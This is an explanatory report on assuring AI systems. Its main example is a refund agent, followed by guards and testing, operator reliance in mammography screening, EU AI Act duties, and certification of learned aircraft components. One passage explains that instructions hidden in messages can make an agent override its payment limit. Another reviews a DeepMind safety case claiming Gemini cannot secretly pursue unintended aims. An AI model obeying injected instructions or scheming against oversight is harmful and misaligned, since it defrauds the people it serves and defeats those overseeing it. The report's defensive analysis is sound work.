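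AWS has since added rules that take earlier actions into account. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules can require a matching approval or keep a running total under a limit. But the total covers only one session, and the software that calls the checkpoint supplies the session's ID, so starting a new session restarts the count. Each rule can look back at most 24 hours. A customer refunded $150 today and $150 next week would still avoid the limit. The firm could address this by having the payment system keep a permanent total for each order and testing it with split refunds several days apart.

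### Why 3,000 clean trials are weak evidence

Suppose the firm puts the limit only in the agent's written instructions. It then runs 3,000 trial conversations, and the agent never pays more than $200 without approval. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million conversations. If each failure cost $300, the shop would lose $300,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if you know nothing else about a system, a clean run of a given length gives you only about an even chance of another clean run of the same length. After 3,000 clean conversations, then, there is about an even chance of a failure in the next 3,000, which a busy shop might get through in a week.

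The firm could run far more trials, perhaps with another AI playing the customers. It would need about 3 million trials without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a million. Even then, the result would hold only if the trials resembled real conversations, the firm judged each one correctly, and the future resembled the past. Fraudsters make that last condition hard to meet. Someone who finds wording that gets a $900 refund will use it again and tell others, so a failure that was rare in the trials could quickly become common.

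A limit in the payment system is much stronger evidence because it works whatever the customer has persuaded the agent to do. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that language models do not reliably separate commands from data. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a message or document that the model reads, and these may override the limit in the agent's own instructions. But the model can move money only by sending a request to other software, which can reject any request over the limit.

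The limit is also simple enough to analyse completely. Cedar has no loops, so a program can translate its rules into mathematical formulas and check them for every possible request instead of a sample. This catches mistakes that people miss. In one of AWS's examples, an extra condition seems to tighten a rule on bulk discounts, but it allows a discount on 73 limited-edition items that the old rule blocked. AWS is promoting its own product here, but a firm could apply the same reasoning to any short, fixed rule in a payment system.

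The analysis covers only the rule. AWS's checkpoint controls only the requests that pass through it, so an overlooked password that lets the agent reach the bank directly would make the proof irrelevant. The firm still needs tests that address the doubts in the table.

Tests are also stronger evidence when engineers already have good reasons to expect success. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who have examined a design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. If the system then completes a test run without failure, they can conclude that it will probably run without failure for another ten times as long. Aircraft makers can use this reasoning to support claims that testing alone could not. A critical system in an airliner must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours, and testing for that long would take one aircraft about 115,000 years.

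### Guard the AI, or study it?

The payment limit is an example of what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective. Engineers surround the AI part with simpler components, called guards, that they can check thoroughly, so that little depends on the AI. The alternative, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek evidence about the AI part itself through careful training, testing and examination. This use of "trustworthiness" is narrower than the ISO/IEC definition. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards but treat the two approaches as ends of a spectrum.

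Guards let engineers make a strong claim about the whole system while assuming very little about the AI. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, however badly the AI flies. Some business software is also starting to rely less on the AI. The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that the company's AI agents sometimes work better when they rely less on language models. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) describes a design in which the model works out what the customer wants and fixed logic carries out critical actions.

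But a guard needs accurate information about the world, and for a driverless car much of that comes from AI. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted where she was going. A perfectly reliable rule against hitting people would not have helped if it had relied on the same software to find them.

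Engineers can build a guard without AI, such as a radar that triggers the brakes. But it may brake too late, or brake hard for a cardboard box, and braking is not the right response to every danger. Engineers could instead use a second AI system as the guard. If each system failed once in 10,000 cases and their failures were unrelated, both would fail together once in 100 million cases. However, the two systems may well misread the same scenes. If the second failed in a tenth of the cases where the first failed, both would fail together once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times as often.

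In a nuclear power station, one system runs the plant, another intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a simple, thoroughly checked system shuts it down if the others fail. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars, in which a second AI system handles most problems smoothly, so a crude emergency brake rarely has to act. The strongest safety claim would still depend on the brake, so engineers would have to show that it covers the dangers that matter.

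Guards also can't enforce a standard that nobody can write as a simple rule. The $200 limit can't establish whether a customer who asks for $80 deserves it. An agent could stay within the limit while refusing every honest request or treating customers with foreign names worse than others. To find such faults, the firm has to study the agent's decisions. It could repeat a request with only the customer's name changed, similar to a check that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for racial and gender bias.

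Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing might be adequate when the stakes are modest, although they say the usual AI benchmarks don't qualify. Their main objection to relying on testing is that engineers don't understand how a trained model works well enough to say why it should behave well in untested cases. Removing race from the training data, for example, may not remove racial bias, because the model can infer race from postcodes.

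Bloomfield and Rushby last revised their report in June 2025, and its low assessment of language models' abilities is now out of date. Their argument for guards still holds, because a model can perform very well on average and still have no known limit on how often a determined fraudster can fool it. For the refund agent, the sensible choice is to use guards to protect the money and customers' private data, and to test the agent's judgement on everything else.

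### From the whole system to the trained part

Engineers who need evidence about an AI component first have to decide what it must do for the whole system to be safe. Researchers at the University of York have developed a pair of linked methods for this, which McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe. One, called SACE, covers a whole autonomous system, such as a driverless car. It has eight phases, which engineers repeat as the design changes:

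1. Define where the system will operate and what it will do there.
2. Identify the situations in which it could cause harm.
3. Set out how it will stay safe in normal and difficult conditions, such as a sudden rainstorm.
4. Turn this into safety requirements for the whole system.
5. Divide those requirements among the components, and show that the design meets them.
6. Work out what happens when a component fails, for example by missing an object.
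7. Plan for situations outside the operating conditions, where handing control to a person may be impossible.
8. Test the system, both in simulation and in chosen scenarios.

The other method, AMLAS, covers the components that engineers build with machine learning, and takes over from the fifth phase. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph needs 20 metres to stop. Its vision software must recognise a person in the road from more than 20 metres away, in any weather the car may drive in. The training data has to include people at that distance, at dusk, in rain, in wheelchairs and half hidden by parked cars. Ten million pictures of people on sunny pavements would not be enough. Engineers then train the software, test it on pictures left out of the training data, and use the results as evidence in the safety case for the whole car.

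Without this link, a good test score may mean little. If the software recognises 99% of pedestrians, the 1% it misses may be distant figures in no danger or children stepping off the kerb. McDermid and colleagues also describe separate checks for errors in the system's picture of its surroundings and for decisions that would be bad even if that picture were perfect. The Uber crash involved the first kind of error.

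McDermid and colleagues point out that the same robot poses different dangers in a factory and in a retirement home. Their methods concentrate on physical harm, so they fit a car better than a refund agent. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, have since proposed a broader argument for AI systems in general. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI*, this argument covers a system's social setting as well as its technology.

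Uncertainty can enter at every stage of such an argument. Engineers may overlook a dangerous situation, set the wrong requirement, collect unrepresentative data or test too little, and the world may change after they finish. Small doubts also add up. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about whether an AI system would help people carry out cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven components, but being 95% confident in its conclusion required being 99.3% confident in each one.

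The refund argument has the same structure, because the main claim needs all four smaller claims to be true. If the firm is 95% sure of each, and its doubts are unrelated, it can be only 81% sure of the whole (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The remaining 19% is the chance that the argument has a flaw somewhere, not the share of large refunds the agent will get wrong. A flaw might let through one bad refund or thousands. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a separate argument for the same conclusion could help. For example, the shop's bank might hold any refund above $200 until an employee confirms it.

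Engineers must also decide how much confidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues note that standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how rigorous the work must be at each level of risk, but that in early 2025 no such standard existed for the most advanced general models.

### What engineers take on trust

The York methods require engineers to show that their training data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The small firm can't do this for a language model it rents. It didn't choose the data, probably can't inspect it, and may not know how the model company tested the model. Even a company that assembles its own data may not label it itself. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that training sets are often so large that another AI system labels them, and they don't consider such labels high quality.

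Engineers of critical systems have long had to use bought-in components whose history they couldn't check, which they call "software of uncertain pedigree". Bloomfield and Rushby say the methods for handling such software closely resemble their own use of guards. Guards are therefore particularly useful to a small firm. If the payment system enforces the $200 limit, the claim about large refunds doesn't depend on the model and will still hold if the model company replaces it overnight, but any claim about the agent's fairness or accuracy would then need new tests.

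The guard may also come from a supplier. A firm that uses AWS's checkpoint relies on AWS to run it as documented. Anyone can inspect the rule languages, which are open source, but the firm can't inspect everything that AWS runs on its own computers. The firm can still test the checkpoint more easily than the model, because the checkpoint should give a definite, predictable answer to every request.

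The firm can reduce what it takes on trust by asking the model company for test results, a fixed version of the model and notice before any change. A small customer may not get all of these. The firm should list anything it still takes on trust as an assumption in the assurance case, with the supplier's name, so that the shop and its insurer know what they are relying on.

### Can people judge their own work?

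The small firm earns nothing from the agent until a shop uses it, so it has a strong motive to find its own argument convincing. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls confirmation bias "a natural concern" in assurance cases, since engineers build the case to support their system. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that case writers' preference for evidence they already believed has contributed to severe accidents.

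The usual reply is to make the search for defeaters part of the work. *Assurance 2.0* asks engineers to record each doubt and how they answered it, and proposes a "countercase", an argument that the main claim is false. Barrett and colleagues want some people, including outsiders, to have the explicit job of finding flaws. In the refund case, someone would have to argue as persuasively as possible that the agent will pay out more than $200 without approval, and would soon think of gift cards and split refunds.

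*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outsiders spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case from Google DeepMind. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The reviewers found that the case didn't define "severe harm". It also didn't specify whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

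The reviewers also challenged a main step in the argument, that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm under ordinary oversight. They pointed to two accidents in which nobody had hidden anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. These accidents weaken the argument for Gemini's safety, though they don't show that the model was dangerous.

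The reviewers could find these weaknesses because Google DeepMind had published its reasoning step by step, and they praised it for being unusually explicit. Good test results alone from the same company would have been just as open to bias and much harder to challenge. An assurance case therefore makes mistakes easier for others to find, even though it doesn't make its writers impartial.

That helps only if someone searches thoroughly for doubts. The Gemini review took about four months of one person's working time, which few buyers of a refund agent would pay for. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process the search can become superficial. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that engineers still describe defeaters inconsistently and in ways that are hard to review, and they propose a standard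 form for recording them.

A small buyer can still test for the problems that matter most to it. Before the shop lets the agent deal with customers, an employee can place a $300 order, request a $150 refund, request the other $150 a week later, and see whether the second refund goes through.

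## What must an operator know to rely on the system?

Once the small firm has made its case for the refund agent, the shop's owner decides for the whole business whether to adopt it. After that, an employee decides many times a day whether to approve the refund on the screen.

The owner is deciding how to run the shop, so she needs to know how refunds, complaints and wages would change if the agent and the staff worked together. Averages suit this decision because she bears the total of all the outcomes. An average is of little use to the employee, who has one $260 request in front of him and needs to know whether the agent has got it right, or at least whether it is the kind of request the agent gets wrong.

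### Too much reliance and too little

Trust is calibrated when a user relies on a system to the right degree. According to Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024) in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, calibration is specific to one user in one situation. The same employee may trust the system to the right degree on late parcels but too much or too little on damaged goods. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, while underreliance means rejecting correct ones. Underreliance can end in disuse, when people ignore the system or switch it off.

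The same fault can lead operators to rely on a system too little or too much. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that recommends where an air traffic controller should fit an unplanned landing into the queue. Its recommendations take too long to understand, so after a few of them the controller may stop looking at them or follow them without understanding them.

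Questionnaires can measure trust, but to measure reliance, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong outputs and count how many of each they accept. They need both counts because the total accepted doesn't show whether people caught the mistakes. Suppose the agent decides 95 claims out of 100 correctly and the employee approves 95 of its decisions. He may have rejected exactly the five mistakes, or he may have approved all five and rejected five good decisions.

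Mistaken advice can mislead even experts. In an experiment that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Real products make far fewer mistakes, and no patient's health was at stake, so a hospital can't tell from these figures how often its own staff would be misled.

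A missing warning can do similar harm. Sánchez also describes a study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% unaided but only 39% with the prompts.

Readers also reject correct advice from the AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports 45 readings in which the second reader missed a cancer. In 13 of them, the AI had flagged the cancer and the reader dismissed the flag. Telling staff to be more sceptical of the AI might therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others.

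Trust can also lag behind changes in a system. Liebherr and colleagues cite research in which people's trust fell more when a system became less reliable than it rose after a similar improvement. If the refund agent makes more errors than usual for a week and the firm then fixes the fault, the employee may keep rejecting good decisions for some time.

### Why the average doesn't help the supervisor

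Suppose the agent decides 10,000 claims and gets 95% of them right. Of these claims, 500 are for items bought in a bundle, and the agent gets only 60% of those right. It makes 200 mistakes on bundles and 300 on the other 9,500 claims, where it is about 97% accurate. An employee who would get 85% of either kind right on his own should rely on the agent for ordinary claims and on his own judgement for bundles. If he knows only the 95% figure, he will defer to the agent on both.

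He can also review the agent's decisions. We assume he catches 80% of the mistakes he reviews and overturns 1% of the correct decisions.

| What the employee checks | Checks | Mistakes caught | Correct decisions overturned | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Every claim | 10,000 | 400 | 95 | 195 |
| Every claim, but so inattentively that he catches only half the mistakes | 10,000 | 250 | 95 | 345 |
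| Flagged claims only, if the system flags every bundle | 500 | 160 | 3 | 343 |
| Flagged claims only, if the system flags half the bundles | 250 | 80 | 2 | 422 |

Checking every claim works best if the employee stays alert, although he causes almost half of the remaining mistakes himself. But staying alert is hard when 19 out of 20 decisions are fine. If his attention slips and he catches only half the mistakes, he does no better than someone who checks only the flagged claims, which takes a twentieth of the work. If mistakes on bundles are the expensive ones, flagging every bundle lets him catch as many of them as he would by checking every claim attentively.

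The flag has to pick out the right claims, though. To write a rule that flags bundles, the firm must already know that bundles cause trouble. The flag also misses the 300 mistakes on ordinary claims, so the shop should check a random sample of unflagged claims. A sample of 300 should contain nine or ten mistakes, and finding 20 would suggest that something has changed.

Breast screening may have a similar problem with women who have had breast surgery or who have small metal clips left from a biopsy. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examines 18 cancers found in such women after a screening mammogram had seemed clear. The AI tool had marked the right spot in only three. The original screening had missed all 18, so these were difficult cases, and the result doesn't show that the tool does worse on these women than on others. But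 it gives a radiologist a reason not to treat a low AI score as reassurance for such a patient.

Supervisors can't always discover a system's weaknesses from their own experience. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in a check of 38,455 hospital stays, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time and had no way to calculate either figure. The organisation that adopts a system has to collect such figures and give them to the people who supervise it.

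### Two generations of mammography software

Organisations can also be wrong about a system's benefit. In 1998 American regulators approved computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

The 2015 study behind Tate's example of cancer-spotting software tested whether the software helped in ordinary practice. It found no benefit, though the software cost more than $400 million a year. The study compared 495,818 mammograms that American radiologists read using the software between 2003 and 2009 with 129,807 that they read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and they found about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The 107 radiologists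 who worked both ways caught 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Nobody assigned the software at random, so radiologists may have used it for harder cases.

A newer system did better in Sweden's MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its false-positive rate was almost the same.

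The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports final rates of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI narrowly met that limit.

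The trial in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* shows that radiologists could do far less reading without a large rise in missed cancers. It also reports "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, improved more clearly. It was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). Most of that gain came from finding extra cancers. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Many of the extra cancers probably have counterparts in the other group that will be found later. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The trial didn't measure such overdiagnosis or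 deaths from breast cancer.

### What was different in Sweden

The Swedish software was better, and the radiologists also used it differently. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.
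3. The radiologist saw the score but first examined the image without any marks on it.
4. The AI's marks then appeared, but only on mammograms that scored 8 or more.
5. The radiologist decided whether to call the woman back for further tests.

Radiologists could use the score to decide which mammograms needed the most attention. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7% whose mammograms scored 10 had 85% of the cancers that screening found. That is one cancer in every 14 mammograms, compared with about one in 5,000 among those that scored 7 or less. With the older American software, even on optimistic assumptions, radiologists would have had to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer they found.

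MASAI, the Swedish trial, tested the software and the procedure together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. American mammograms usually have one reader, and the 2015 study tested whether software helped that reader, while MASAI tested whether software could replace much of the second reader's work. A hospital that bought the software used in MASAI but put marks on every image, or let trainees read alone, couldn't count on getting the same results. The trial also used only one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one version of the AI.

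Results from other countries are similar. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in German screening was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark it rose from 7.0 to 8.2, while false positives fell from 2.4% to 1.6%. Neither study was a randomised trial, so other differences may explain part of the improvement. Health authorities elsewhere still want local evidence. In November 2026, England launched a programme that will test AI tools on nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

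### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

Sánchez doubts that explaining its answers makes a system easier to supervise, as many designers hope it will. Software often generates the explanation after the answer, as an approximation of how the model reached it, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. A persuasive explanation may make people trust wrong answers as well as right ones, though Sánchez rates the evidence for this as suggestive rather than firm.

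Tate proposes judging explanations for operators by whether they improve appropriate reliance. The shop could test this by showing staff the same decisions with and without explanations. Suppose explanations raise the share of correct decisions that staff accept from 80% to 90%, but also raise the share of mistakes they accept from 30% to 60%. Over 10,000 claims at 95% accuracy, staff would accept 950 more correct decisions and 150 more mistakes. If rejecting a correct decision wastes five minutes and accepting a mistake costs the shop $200, the explanations do more harm than good.

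How far an operator can rely on a system depends largely on how easily they can check its answers. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but checking a fluently written diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one. In a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests the difficulty of checking as one possible reason that access to the model didn't help more. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a stronger one wouldn't necessarily help more if doctors still couldn't tell when to accept its advice.

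Training isn't a complete answer either. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the bad advice.

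Confidence scores address the supervisor's problem more directly, but only if they are lower when the system is more likely to be wrong. A refund agent that reported 95% confidence on every claim would be exactly right on average but no use to the employee, because bundle claims would get the same score as all the others. Larwood and colleagues point out that AI systems routinely lack techniques for estimating their own uncertainty. The MASAI risk scores did separate mammograms that needed close attention from those that didn't. But every radiologist saw the scores when reading for the AI group, so the trial can't show how much seeing them helped.

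### What the operator should receive

Before the agent deals with customers, the firm should give the shop:

- **The operating conditions.** These include the languages, currencies, products and types of claim that the firm has tested. For mammography software, they would include the machines and the patients.
- **The known failures**, with an accuracy figure for each important kind of case. The 60% for bundles should stand next to the 95%.
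- **Signs of trouble** that staff can notice, such as a jump in refunds to new accounts, or different answers to the same claim. Larwood and colleagues also suggest a warning when a system approaches the edge of its operating conditions, though they admit that this can be hard to detect.
- **A way to stop the agent**, including who may use it, how quickly it works and what happens to claims in progress.
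- **Training** on real decisions, with some mistakes planted among them and feedback on which ones the employee missed.

The shop has to monitor its own employees. Larwood and colleagues recommend looking for unusual patterns in how operators accept the system's outputs. An employee who approves 300 refunds in a row at four seconds each probably isn't checking them, and the owner should know that before she counts his approval as a safeguard.

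Stopping the agent is only useful if people can still do its job. If a shop has dismissed its support staff, nobody will be left to pay refunds when it switches off the agent. Staff who remain may also lose skill. In four Polish centres, doctors began using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that the share of unaided examinations in which they found one fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the fall, but the result is still a reason to let staff keep practising without the AI.

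### What EU law requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act calls operators "deployers". Most of their duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Under Article 26, a deployer of such a system must:

- use it according to the provider's instructions;
- assign its supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
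- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to pose a risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and tell people when it helps make certain decisions about them.

Public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The provider handles the conformity assessment and must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. It must also design the system so that supervisors can override or stop it, and can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

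These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For high-risk AI built into products, it is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so a hospital that uses high-risk mammography software has until August 2028.

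The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because the Act doesn't list deciding shop refunds as a high-risk use. Article 26 then wouldn't apply to the shop, and the Act wouldn't require the firm to supply instructions of this kind. The owner would have to ask for the accuracy figures, the warnings and the off switch to be included in the contract before she signs it.

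## What must a certifier see before approving the system?

The shop's owner can refuse to sign until she has seen the accuracy figures, but her customers, airline passengers and pedestrians near a robotaxi have to rely on a certifier's verdict. The certifier must therefore see enough evidence to reach its own verdict instead of repeating the engineers' claims.

### Acting for people who can't check

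*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) borrows many of the rules that keep financial auditors independent of the companies they examine. It covers outside auditors of the companies that build the most advanced AI, but most of the rules would suit any certifier. The person who leads an audit should own no shares in the audited company. The audit firm should keep auditing separate from consulting and shouldn't earn much of its income from one client (other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15%). The fee must not depend on the result. Even a fixed fee puts pressure on an auditor if the company can hire a more lenient one next year, so Brundage and colleagues want the field to move away from having audited companies pay their auditors.

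A certifier also has to treat applicants alike. If one robotaxi company must test its cars at night, its competitor should too. That requires written criteria, but engineers who know the exact tests can design a system to pass them. Brundage and colleagues want common criteria, with auditors free to choose their own methods and to run tests the company can't watch. In a driving test, learners likewise know what the examiner will mark but not which route they will drive.

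Certifiers get more blame for a bad approval than for a slow one. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, and a robotaxi fleet covering the same miles would injure 20. If the certifier takes an extra year to decide, 80 more people get hurt, but none of them can tell that the delay was responsible. If it approves the fleet, the 20 people injured by the robotaxis know which decision to blame. The certifier therefore has a reason to ask for one more test even when waiting does more harm. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, warn that demanding too little assurance puts the public at risk today, while demanding too much may stifle innovation and leave society exposed to later shocks.

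### Approving a product, a process or an organisation

Certifiers approve different things, and an approval of one says little about the others.

| Approval of | What the certifier examines | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| A product | One version of the system, with its test results and safety argument | That a later version, or the same version used elsewhere, will work as well |
| A process | How engineers design, test, document and change their systems | That any particular system made this way is good enough |
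| An organisation | Whether a company has the staff, money, procedures and authority to do its job | That the company did the job properly this time |

For the refund agent, a product approval would cover the $200 limit in this version, connected to this shop's payment system. An auditor of the small firm's process might confirm that it reviews every change and records every failed test, without trying a split refund. An approval of the organisation would mean that the firm has enough competent people to fix faults and enough money to pay for its mistakes, though it could still write a bad rule.

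Regulators often don't have enough experts to examine every detail of a product, so they approve the organisation that makes it. This can be dangerous, as it was with the Boeing 737 Max. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing's own employees to do much of the certification work. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2017, and over the next two years 346 people died in two crashes in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, and that the FAA had delegated too much to see the problem itself.

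### The EU lets many companies check themselves

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market must first show that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act calls this a conformity assessment. Who carries it out depends on the kind of system:

- For most stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, the company assesses itself.
- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, it may assess itself only if it has fully applied official European standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work.
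- For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the existing rules for that product. Software that helps doctors diagnose disease usually needs a notified body.

Whichever route applies, the company must compile a technical file. It covers the system's purpose and design, where the training data came from and how people labelled it, the risks, how people will supervise the system, and the test results. The file must also give accuracy figures for the specific groups of people the system is meant to be used on, not just an overall average. The company also needs a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, and the assessment covers these procedures too.

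Besides reviewing the file, a notified body can examine the training and test data, demand more tests or run its own. If it has exhausted every other reasonable way to check the system, it can ask for access to the trained model.

In a self-assessment, nobody outside the company does any of this. The company checks its own file and procedures, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules. A job applicant who sees that mark on recruitment software might assume an official has examined it, when probably none has. If the company breaks the rules and an authority finds out, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That gives it a reason to be honest, but the authority will often learn of a problem only after the software has rejected people.

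For machine learning, certifiers mainly lack a measure of what is good enough. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. If recruitment software wrongly rejects 8% of qualified applicants, a certifier cannot tell from the Act whether that is acceptable. European standards bodies are supposed to make the requirements more precise, and a company that follows these "harmonised" standards is legally presumed to comply.

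The European Commission asked for these standards by April 2025, but they are late, and the delay was a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The first standard to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covers quality management. It deals with process, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular system is accurate enough. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* describes another, which will set general requirements and lead to more detailed standards on matters such as robustness, accuracy, data and human oversight.

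StandICT.eu also notes that it is difficult to match the parties in the Act with the roles people have in industry. The refund firm, the model company and a shop that rewrites the agent's instructions all shape what the agent does. If a system like this were high-risk, a certifier would need to know which of them is responsible for each requirement, and whether that party can get the evidence from the others.

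### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation certifiers are experienced at checking software in detail, but their usual methods don't work on a trained neural network. For critical aircraft software, engineers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement, and show that their tests have run all of the code. In a network that finds runways in camera images, no line of code corresponds to "recognise a runway in fog". That ability, if it exists, is spread over millions of numbers learned from examples. Testing the network on a few pictures may run every line of code but reveal almost nothing about how well it recognises runways in fog.

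The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an alternative called learning assurance, which moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. In November 2025 it published its first formal proposal for rules on AI trustworthiness in aviation. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

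SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, have drafted a joint standard for developing such components. SAE numbers it ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers it ED-324. For the runway detector, the applicant would have to show that:

1. it has defined the operating conditions, including the airports, weather, light and camera angles;
2. the training and test data cover those conditions in the right proportions;
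3. the trained network meets its requirements on data that the engineers didn't use to train it;
4. the network still does so after they have converted it to run on the aircraft's computer, which may round its numbers differently;
5. the rest of the aircraft can cope when the network is wrong.

The applicant submits this evidence with a plan for how it will show compliance. EASA decides which parts to examine itself and which to leave to the applicant's design organisation. That organisation needs its own EASA approval, so an aircraft certificate depends on approval of both the aircraft and the organisation that designed it.

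A certifier needs to see how the engineers collected their test images as well as how many they have. Images from one landing look nearly alike, so a network that fails in one will probably fail in many of the others. Suppose the engineers film 1,000 landings, take 1,000 images from each, and the network finds the runway in all one million. They have tested 1,000 landings, so by the rule of three, the result shows only that the network fails in fewer than about 1 landing in 333. Counting every image as an independent test would wrongly put the failure rate below 3 in a million.

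Aviation still lacks a way to show that a learned component can meet the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In its 2024 guidance, EASA expected to limit the use of machine learning in the two most demanding classes of software until it had more experience. An applicant can avoid part of this problem by adding guards, for example by comparing the runway position given by the network with the one from satellite navigation.

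The FAA has moved more slowly towards detailed rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes networks that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight. FAA inspectors can examine the first kind before it carries passengers, but the second could change after they approve it.

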